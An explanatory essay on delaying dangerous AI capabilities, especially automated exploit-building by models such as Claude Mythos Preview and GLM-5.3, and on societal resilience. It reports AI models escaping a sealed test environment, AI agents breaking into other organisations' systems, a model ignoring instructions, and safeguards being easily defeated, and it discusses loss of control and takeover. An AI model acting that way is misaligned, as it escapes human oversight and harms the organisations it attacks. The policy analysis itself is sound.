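# Delaying the Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities and Preparing Society for Them

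## What it means to delay a capability, forecast it and prepare for it

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. These capabilities tend to appear first in a few expensive systems and later in cheap ones that anyone can run. Governments and AI companies can reduce the harm in two broad ways. They can delay the spread by limiting who gets the systems or the computer chips they depend on. They can also forecast which capabilities are coming and make society better able to withstand them, for instance by fixing flaws in software or stockpiling protective equipment. Most proposals combine the two approaches, and people disagree about how much to rely on each.

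A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to a service, where the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Researchers with little money can then study and adapt a model they could never have trained, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But publishing the weights permanently removes the developer's controls, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can remove the safeguards. Websites that host models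 can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already on private computers.

### One capability, from a closed model to an open one

The ability to find and exploit flaws in software followed this whole path during 2026. It has two parts, which the research group Epoch AI warns against conflating. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the software, such as a line of code that mishandles an unusual input. Exploiting it means building a working attack, known as an exploit, that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take it over.

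Early in 2026 the best models could find software flaws but seldom exploit them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and the model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April, produced 181 in the same experiment. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an attack overnight and found a complete one in the morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and says the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

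Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could start securing important software before attackers had a comparable tool. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

The comparable tool came from the Chinese company Z.ai, which announced a model called GLM-5.3 in August. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent the time on safety evaluations with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's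 competitor Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

An outside test produced more modest results. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. This gap matters less for spread than it seems to, because GLM-5.3 made much of what was new in April available to everyone without matching the best model of September.

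The capability proliferated when the weights were published for anyone to download. Proliferation means the spread of a capability to people whose use of it no developer or government can restrict. The theft of a closed model's weights would also count, but a service that admits a few hundred vetted firms does not, because the developer can still cut them off.

A dangerous capability can spread without yet causing harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but an attacker would still have to put such a page where victims would find it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) uses this case to argue that several conditions must be met before a flaw does damage. Lambert had written in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos itself had become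 public in April. Critical flaws in widely used software then emerged in a rush that some people called "Black October", and there were reports of hacks. Lambert largely kept his view, but he admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry handles software.

### Where delay, forecasting and resilience act on that path

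Delay changes when the capability spreads. Anthropic's restrictions and Z.ai's two-week hold both came after the capability first appeared and before it was released to everyone. But a developer that restricts its own model delays the capability only until someone else can build and release an equivalent. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, for example, but it had no say over GLM-5.3.

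Forecasting affects how early people know that the capability is coming, both when it first appears and when it spreads. The public had little notice of its first appearance in April. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that its best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The later spread was much easier to foresee. Anthropic wrote in its April announcement, which Lambert quotes, that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in this field by months, but warned that its result could not show whether they would also repeat the spring's unusually large jump.

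Resilience reduces the harm a capability causes once it has spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". A hospital might resist cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at every login, and absorb an attack by dividing its network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Offline backups would let it recover without paying a ransom, and it could report the incident to help other organisations adapt.

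*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines a closely related term, adaptation, as "reducing the expected negative impacts" of a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, or spread. The definition holds both the capability and its spread constant. Repairing a browser therefore counts as adaptation because it makes the same capability less harmful in the same hands, while a rule that keeps a model off the market does not, because it changes who has the capability. The paper reserves "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, a narrower sense than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, but both usages treat adaptation as an activity and resilience as a property of a society.

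Exposure is the period when a dangerous capability is widely available but the defences against it are not yet in place. For software, it began when GLM-5.3's weights became public, and it ends for each flaw when users of the affected program have installed a fix. Delay shortens exposure by making it start later, and adaptation shortens it by making it end sooner. Forecasting helps by letting defenders begin work earlier.

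Delaying a capability, forecasting it and preparing for it are separate goals, because any of them can succeed while the others fail. In April Anthropic had complete control over access to Mythos Preview, yet maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Staff and contractors had to check the serious reports by hand to avoid swamping the maintainers, who then had to write the repairs. If the restriction had lasted for years and the repairs had never come, the delay would have succeeded and the preparation failed. Conversely, if a model leaked on the day it was finished, an organisation with a divided network and good backups might still suffer little damage, even if it hadn't foreseen that particular model. Foresight doesn't guarantee action either. Bernardi and colleagues recall that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely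 understood.

Each goal also depends on different people. The few companies that train frontier models can delay a capability, as can governments with power over those companies or the supply of chips. Forecasts depend on those who test models, such as AISI or the developers' own researchers. Making society resilient falls to a far larger and more scattered group, including volunteers who maintain free software, hospital administrators, electricity companies and local governments. Many of them have never dealt with an AI developer. Their incentives are also weak. Bengio and colleagues observe that each party tends to invest too little because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely.

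One measure can still serve more than one goal. Project Glasswing kept a tool from attackers while giving it to defenders.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

How feasible a delay is depends on what a government wants to delay. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of aim in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. One example is a policy that limits how many companies or countries can train such systems. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, and training it may now take hundreds of thousands of leading chips in one computing cluster. Purchases on that scale are hard to hide, so export controls on chips have a realistic chance of working.

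A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability, however cheap it becomes. For example, a policy might aim to stop anyone from obtaining a model that could help a novice hack the US power grid. The cost of training a model to a fixed level falls over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Using a capability gets cheaper too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. As the price falls, a government that wants to keep enforcing the target has to watch more and smaller actors. Bernardi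 and colleagues think these might one day include individual citizens, and call such oversight both impractical and undesirable.

A capability can be limited to frontier models at first and then spread beyond them. In April, only a frontier model could build sophisticated exploits unaided, so restricting that model also restricted the capability. By September, frontier models had advanced further, and anyone could download a model with that capability for free.

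Toner reports that some people object to this distinction. They argue that the frontier is what counts even for misuse, because whoever holds the strongest model can defend against anything weaker. For example, this year's AI could design a vaccine against a virus designed with last year's. She accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of preparing rather than as a reason to restrict access in general. The patching figures from April support her view, at least for the early weeks. The defenders had the strongest model in existence, but the human work of checking and repairing held them up.

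### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is when a person intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems escape all human control and people have "no clear path to regaining control", which can happen without anyone intending it. The same model can raise both concerns. Irregular ran its attack scenarios on GLM-5.3 to see what the model could do for an attacker, and AsiaOne reports that in separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

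Restricting access to a model does much more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. Criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, but a system might escape its developer's control inside the developer's own data centre, before any customer has used it. Delay helps against that danger only if it postpones building the system.

Writers disagree on whether adaptation helps against loss of control. Toner argues for it only against misuse, because societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues also apply it to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies hand over decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient, until people no longer effectively oversee what matters. Their remedies include limits on automation in high-stakes work, audits, and protection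 for whistleblowers. These take time to work, so they would suit a gradual loss of control better than a sudden one.

People also mix up the two dangers in public argument. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, which means preventing proliferation for a time or indefinitely, turn out to fear an AI takeover at least as much as misuse when pressed. She suspects that they talk about hackers and bioterrorists because it sounds more respectable, and that this makes them seem to be asking for a permanent clampdown, which many of them do not want.

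### Four positions

Some people, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, want to deny malicious actors access indefinitely to models that could enable catastrophic misuse, by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Others put resilience first. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would put most of the money and effort into defences. Toner and others favour a short delay, so that defences can be put in place during the adaptation buffer, the interval between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability. A fourth group would slow the most advanced developers, because they fear that new systems will arrive faster than anyone can learn to control them or prepare for what they make possible.

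## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the fullest case for denying malicious actors access to dangerous AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They want states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, to compete by strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They call this last part nonproliferation, and a government could adopt it without the other two.

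### The argument

The argument has four premises: capable models reduce the skill a person needs to cause mass harm, some people will try to use them that way, one success could be catastrophic, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

The evidence that models reduce the skill needed to cause harm is stronger for software than for biology. Anthropic's untrained engineers showed this effect in software with Mythos Preview, while developers have mostly reported only that they cannot rule out the danger in biology. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recounts. The biosecurity group SecureBio later reviewed Claude Opus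 4.6 and rated the risk of a catastrophe involving known types of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It rated the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

*How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram and other terrorist groups already use AI, though they have had trouble with it. Such groups mostly want AI for purposes far removed from mass killing. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses and predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But a few groups have sought to kill on a large scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried and failed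 to make effective biological weapons before it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The argument holds even if very few people would attempt an attack. Suppose that one capable person in 10,000 would attempt one in a given year. The chance that at least one person tries that year is about 1% if 100 people have the ability, and about 63% if 10,000 do. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone might worry about more people gaining the ability even when nearly all of them are harmless.

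Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that defenders with the same models could limit the damage from a successful attack. A virus can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine, and the operators of power and water systems are slow to patch equipment that has to run all the time. The Center for AI Safety repeated the point about software in *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* in September 2026, noting that attackers can scan thousands of systems for one weakness while defenders repair one device at a time. More than 100 US water facilities suffered cyberattacks that July, and in August the US cybersecurity agency warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against the kind of equipment these facilities use. These attacks were serious but not catastrophic. The center limits its comparison with nuclear weapons to future systems that could attack critical infrastructure from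 start to finish without human help.

Hardly anyone disputes that model weights cannot be recalled once they are released. Restricting a harmless model is therefore an easier mistake to correct than publishing a dangerous one, because a government can lift the restriction a year later.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

Compute security, the first of three controls that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. A seller would need a licence that names the buyer, and the buyer would need permission to resell or move the chips. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The proposal also includes changes to the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, so that a chip could confirm its location and stop working if it had been smuggled.

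These measures could stop a terrorist group from training a powerful model or running one on a large scale. They do little against a group that downloads a finished model and runs it on a few machines. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model that was cheap to run, Pan and Cheng wrote in *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025) that detection of misuse for weapons of mass destruction had "gone out the window", because such a model needs no connection to a large data centre.

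Information security means guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft. Anyone who steals them gets the product of an enormous training run without having to do the training. The proposed standard of protection is meant to stop terrorists, not superpowers. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks explained that protecting against a superpower would take many years and that a company would lose much of its workforce, since it would have to require security clearances and perhaps move people into secure facilities.

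Even the lower standard may be hard to meet. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and were on the internet for several days before the company realised. A company that takes days to notice its own models attacking other firms might also miss a careful thief stealing their weights, although the escape itself didn't require theft.

Securing model weights also doesn't help when developers release them publicly. The best open-weight models are Chinese, as a blogger called Sophie points out in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, while the leading Western companies increasingly keep their best models closed. Even if those companies had perfect security, a terrorist could still download an open-weight Chinese model such as GLM-5.3.

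Safeguards are meant for malicious users who do gain access to a model. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and reserve sensitive help for vetted customers, such as professional virologists. Hendrycks said in the podcast that testing a model for malicious uses takes about a week and that safeguards against catastrophic uses are "pretty easy" to add.

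Many developers have failed to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious actors, or have not tried. Three in five AI models failed a safety test run by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026). Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers mostly used DeepSeek, partly because it refuses fewer requests, but that some had also got help from ChatGPT and Claude Code. The developer of a closed model can at least fix flaws in its safeguards after finding them, whereas an open model's safeguards are easy and inexpensive to remove by further training, according to Klyman and Piliero in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024).

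If one capable developer publishes its weights, two of the three controls therefore fail. Restrictions on chips still limit how many copies a rogue group can run and whether it can train a stronger model, but they no longer prevent the group from getting the capability.

### Terrorists rather than rival powers

The strategy treats great powers differently from terrorists. For great powers, it proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project threatened to give that rival overwhelming power. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to AI far beyond human ability could probably dominate every other state, and that the others could not trust it to hold back. The case for keeping expert help with viruses away from a cult does not depend on this plan or the reasoning behind it.

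In the podcast, Hendrycks called biological and chemical weapons "poor man's atom bombs". A superpower gains little from them but has much to fear if others get them, so he thinks the United States and China have a common interest in stopping their spread, as they do under the Biological Weapons Convention. He doesn't expect a model that is good at virology to give either country a reason to sabotage the other, though a model that could find hidden nuclear submarines might.

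The two parts conflict over secrecy. Hendrycks thinks great powers seeing into each other's AI projects can be stabilising, and compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed mutual inspection. But the same laboratories should be impenetrable to terrorists. That may be achievable, since a superpower's spies are much better than a terrorist group's. However, a state that has stolen a dangerous model must then guard it as well as the original owner did. If the state is careless or decides to publish the model, the restriction fails through no fault of the company that built it.

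Neither deterrence nor measures aimed at terrorists suit state-backed hackers very well. Hendrycks argued in 2025 that superpowers leave each other's power grids alone because the victim would retaliate. In July 2026, hackers thought to be Iranian broke into a British power plant and shut it down for four days. If Iran was behind the attack, fear of retaliation did not prevent it. A policy designed to stop terrorists from stealing model weights may not stop a state's intelligence service either.

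### The nuclear comparison

One proposal is for governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. The basic physics of a bomb is in textbooks, so nuclear nonproliferation relies heavily on controlling this material, which is scarce and made in plants that are hard to hide. The comparison holds only to the extent that AI also depends on something equally hard to get.

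Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they accept that training a leading model takes finite physical inputs. They say the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

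*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine from Hendrycks's own centre, makes a sharper critique. It argues that AI has no ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. Smugglers have reportedly moved Nvidia's advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have strong reasons to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

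Some later events support the critics. The Center for AI Safety noted a report in August 2026 that China was starting to mass-produce deep-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, a market that ASML dominates. Schmidt said in Washington in May that the limits on chip sales to China, which he had worked hard for, were beginning to fail, according to IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026). He said that Chinese developers had built top models on weaker hardware, and he disliked their enthusiasm for open models, which nobody controls. But this evidence is about a superpower, and a terrorist group cannot build a chip industry. Tracking chips might still keep such a group from training its own model, even if the same policy fails against China.

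The comparison with uranium works much less well for weights. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing when a country ships reactors, centrifuges or fuel across a border. But weights are a computer file, and copying them leaves the original in place.

Like bomb designs, published AI research cannot be contained. Its spread also weakens hardware controls, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. This weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, since a bomb design is useless to someone without plutonium.

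Critics also see a difference in how people use nuclear technology and AI. A country can run a light-water reactor for electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can watch for enrichment to that level. Klyman and Piliero see no such dividing line in AI, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Hendrycks offers a partial answer by discussing specific capabilities instead of AI in general. Few people need expert help with dangerous viruses, so a company could restrict that help without most customers noticing. This answer works less well for hacking, because a very large number of defenders need the same skills that help attackers.

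AI Frontiers also observes that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This is a reason not to divide states into those with AI and those without it, as one might with nuclear weapons. The difference matters less for terrorism, because a model that enables a novice to finish a working pathogen has crossed an important threshold, though testers may not know which model has crossed it.

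The best reply to the critics is that controls can be worth having even if they are incomplete or temporary. India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the nonproliferation regime, but few people conclude that the regime was pointless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense" and that it buys time to make society more resilient. AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give the country imposing them "a window of time", and says the real question is what to do with it. In the invented example above, keeping the pool at 100 people instead of 10,000 for two years would reduce the chance of an attempt in that period from about 86% to 2%, even if the controls collapsed afterward.

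That reply supports a more modest policy than the comparison with uranium suggests. If controls only gain time, their value depends on how long they last and what people do in that time. Toner objects that maintaining them would also become steadily more intrusive as the capability gets cheaper.

Pan and Cheng, who study weapons proliferation, take the danger seriously but doubt that inspection can deal with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no mandate to monitor AI models. They suggest a global tax on AI products that rises with each product's assessed potential to help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Developers that help counter the spread of such weapons would receive offsets. The tax is meant partly to encourage developers to "restrict public access to the most dangerous models", so this alternative to nonproliferation would still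 limit the spread of dangerous capabilities somewhat, through a financial incentive.

### Which premises the other positions accept

People with different views on open-weight AI accept that released weights cannot be recalled. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel start from this fact in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), though they reject a simple choice between open and closed AI. In Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they propose stronger safeguards, more resilient societies, and standards that set clear thresholds for releasing weights. Those who put resilience first also accept that weights cannot be recalled, but they disagree with Hendrycks about whether governments can prevent the release.

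Toner, who favours only a short delay, also accepts that some people will misuse powerful models. People who want to slow the most advanced developers can accept all four premises and still find them too narrow, because an AI system that escapes human control could cause harm without a terrorist directing it.

The likelihood of catastrophe is more contested. In June 2025, the critics in AI Frontiers were still unsure whether the danger of AI helping unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that by October 2026, leading developers and government AI institutes were treating a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Developers had also begun to act on this concern, and CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026)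 notes that companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models.

The public dispute in 2026 has centred on open weights. Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said in October that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has stated a narrower position than Princen's. On the other side, more than 50 companies signed a letter in July calling open-weight models essential to American leadership in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter. The signatories argued from economic growth and competition. They did not ask for every model to be open, and they wrote of "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine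 frontier problems".

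## The case for putting resilience first

If controls on AI mainly gain time, a government has to decide how to divide its effort between them and defences that will still work once the controls fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour putting most of that effort into the defences. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

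Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse. A hospital may take years to fit an AI system into its routines, while a criminal who wants to attack the hospital can start using it immediately. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, doesn't claim otherwise. Its case for hope about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and it argues that society can shift that balance.

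### One chokepoint or many defences

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It works only while a few companies hold the dangerous models and guard them well. If the weights leak, or someone finds a much cheaper way to train an equivalent model, everyone loses protection at once. Resilience instead spreads defences across society. A thief who gets past a company's spam filter still has to get past the browser's warnings and the limits on what one employee's account can open. A break-in at one hospital leaves the next hospital's defences intact.

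They also think restrictions create new weaknesses. When only a few companies can build strong models, many products depend on the same one, and a flaw in it endangers them all. The worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s did so much damage partly because so many computers ran the same software. Outside researchers also lose the close access to models that safety work requires. And a government that relies on restrictions may neglect other defenses.

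Brittleness is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but a weaker reason to have none, since a country could guard the chokepoint and also secure its hospitals. The 2025 essay nonetheless advises policymakers to reject nonproliferation. To justify that advice, one must also believe that the restrictions do too much harm or draw effort away from the defences.

The essay is nearly as doubtful about safeguards inside the model. A phishing scammer might search social media for likely victims, have a model write each of them a persuasive email, and then use the passwords they give up. The model receives only the request for a persuasive email, which a marketing department might also send. Detailed personal information about the user could help the model tell the two apart, but that information would itself be worth stealing.

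This argument is convincing for email but much less so for virology, where a request for help making a virus spread more easily reveals far more about its purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather stop a bioweapon later, when the attacker has to buy materials and equipment.

### From a capability to the harm it does

Bernardi and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for these later points, dividing the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Training a model to refuse requests, or limiting who can access it, acts on development or diffusion. Adaptation acts on the other three stages. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence keeps that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits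 the wider impact if the harm occurs.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a new model to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer. Sending them is the harmful use. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later. For example, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign government that copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

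To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. Governments could also threaten punishment. Although courts punish people only after an attack, the threat works earlier, when a criminal is deciding whether to try.

The company could defend itself by training its staff and installing software that flags suspicious messages. It could also let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, so that a criminal who fooled anyone else would gain little.

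The remedies are less obvious. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the files cannot trust them. The government could discourage the weapon's engineers from working for the buyer, because stolen designs are often hard to use without the engineers' unwritten knowledge.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer companion to the paper, applies the same scheme to phishing for money. Spam filters and public warnings are defences there too, but the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims. Although the emails in the two cases might look much alike, the remedies differ so much that planners need to choose a particular harm before they can say how to limit it.

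Attackers change their methods, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps that society has to keep repeating:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best responses in place and measure how well they work.

For spear phishing, a developer might test how convincing a model's messages are before releasing it, and a government agency might collect reports of real attacks afterwards. Researchers could then run trials to compare a better filter with more staff training, counting any genuine emails blocked against the filter. Companies would adopt whatever worked, check whether criminals were stealing fewer passwords, and repeat the process when the next model changed the attacks.

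The cycle can begin before a danger arrives. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI systems that find software flaws. The cycle can also be very slow. According to the companion piece, safer cars, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. By then, manufacturers had been mass-producing cars for more than half a century.

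Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage may be permanent. They therefore present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and want developers to release frontier systems in stages so that society has more time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan list much the same defences but expect far less from controls on models.

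### Worms and flaw-finding tools

Their confidence comes largely from the history of computer security. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, caused billions of dollars in damage as the internet grew. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems harder to attack, testing their products automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. They also began to offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

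Automated flaw-finding tools came next. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash, while a symbolic execution engine works through the different paths the program's code could take. Both find flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. According to the 2026 essay, defenders gained more from these tools than attackers because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing and the security industry funded much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already absorbed one superhuman advance in finding flaws without extraordinary government intervention.

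Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a time attackers had a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They even find it plausible that government action to improve security would have reduced the harm. They expect the transition to AI to be rough too, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at risk.

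The history of fuzzers is reassuring about the discovery of flaws but offers little evidence about their exploitation. A fuzzer reports a crash, and a skilled person then has to turn the crash into an attack. Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can do both. Worms are a closer comparison because a worm is a finished attack that spreads by itself. They are also the case in which defenders suffered most before they caught up.

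In *Restrictive AI cyber policy* (Saxe, 2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe gives other reasons to expect defenders to benefit. He argues that they outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check their software before they release it. He also argues that AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do, because they can already break into almost any organisation. He would make the strongest hacking models widely available through closed services that monitor for abuse. But his point about skilled attackers leaves out unskilled ones, and the case for denying access depends heavily on how many new people gain the ability to hack.

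In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that advances in automated flaw-finding tend to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless this changed. By September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, they thought it plausible that better agents would change it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking and had trusted companies too much to take basic precautions. They still want to respond by helping defenders, but their argument against restricting hacking tools depended on defenders keeping the advantage, which they now consider uncertain.

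The following month, a newly discovered flaw let attackers take over computers running websites on unpatched versions of PHP, a common programming language. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Hackening* that the plan was to deploy the fix before announcing the flaw, but word leaked more than six hours early. Even when a repair is well organised, attackers may learn of the flaw before the fix is in place.

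### Dangers that nobody foresaw

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI, then asks what happens if it is wrong. He grants that new technologies normally bring financial bubbles, lost jobs and poor safety at first, but writes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

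In their reply in the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan set out Thompson's objection more fully. The objection is that every general-purpose technology creates risks that are hard to predict from earlier ones, but AI's risks are emergent, meaning that they arise without anyone planning them and even the developers may not foresee them. Thompson thinks this could force a government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits is a good example for his argument, because Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for it.

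Kapoor and Narayanan had partly anticipated the objection. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that cars and social media also had effects on society that nobody predicted, because such effects emerge from how people and technology interact. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users likewise surprised most observers. But these effects build up as millions of people use a product, and institutions can observe them as they develop, whereas an unexpected ability to write exploits can be present in a model on the day its training ends.

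In their 2026 reply, they answer the objection more directly, arguing that resilience improves the response to harm wherever it comes from. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whether the attacker was a teenager, a foreign spy or an unsupervised AI agent. If nobody can predict which model will be dangerous, that is a reason to invest in defences that don't depend on such predictions.

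Some defences do depend on knowing the danger in advance. A vaccine stockpile protects people only against the diseases that someone prepared for. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves described the best approach to AI safety as identifying particular risks and addressing each one. They named hacking, biological attacks and military AI, but a danger that surprised even AI developers would not yet be on anyone's list. Thompson's objection therefore has little force against backups but considerable force against specialised defences.

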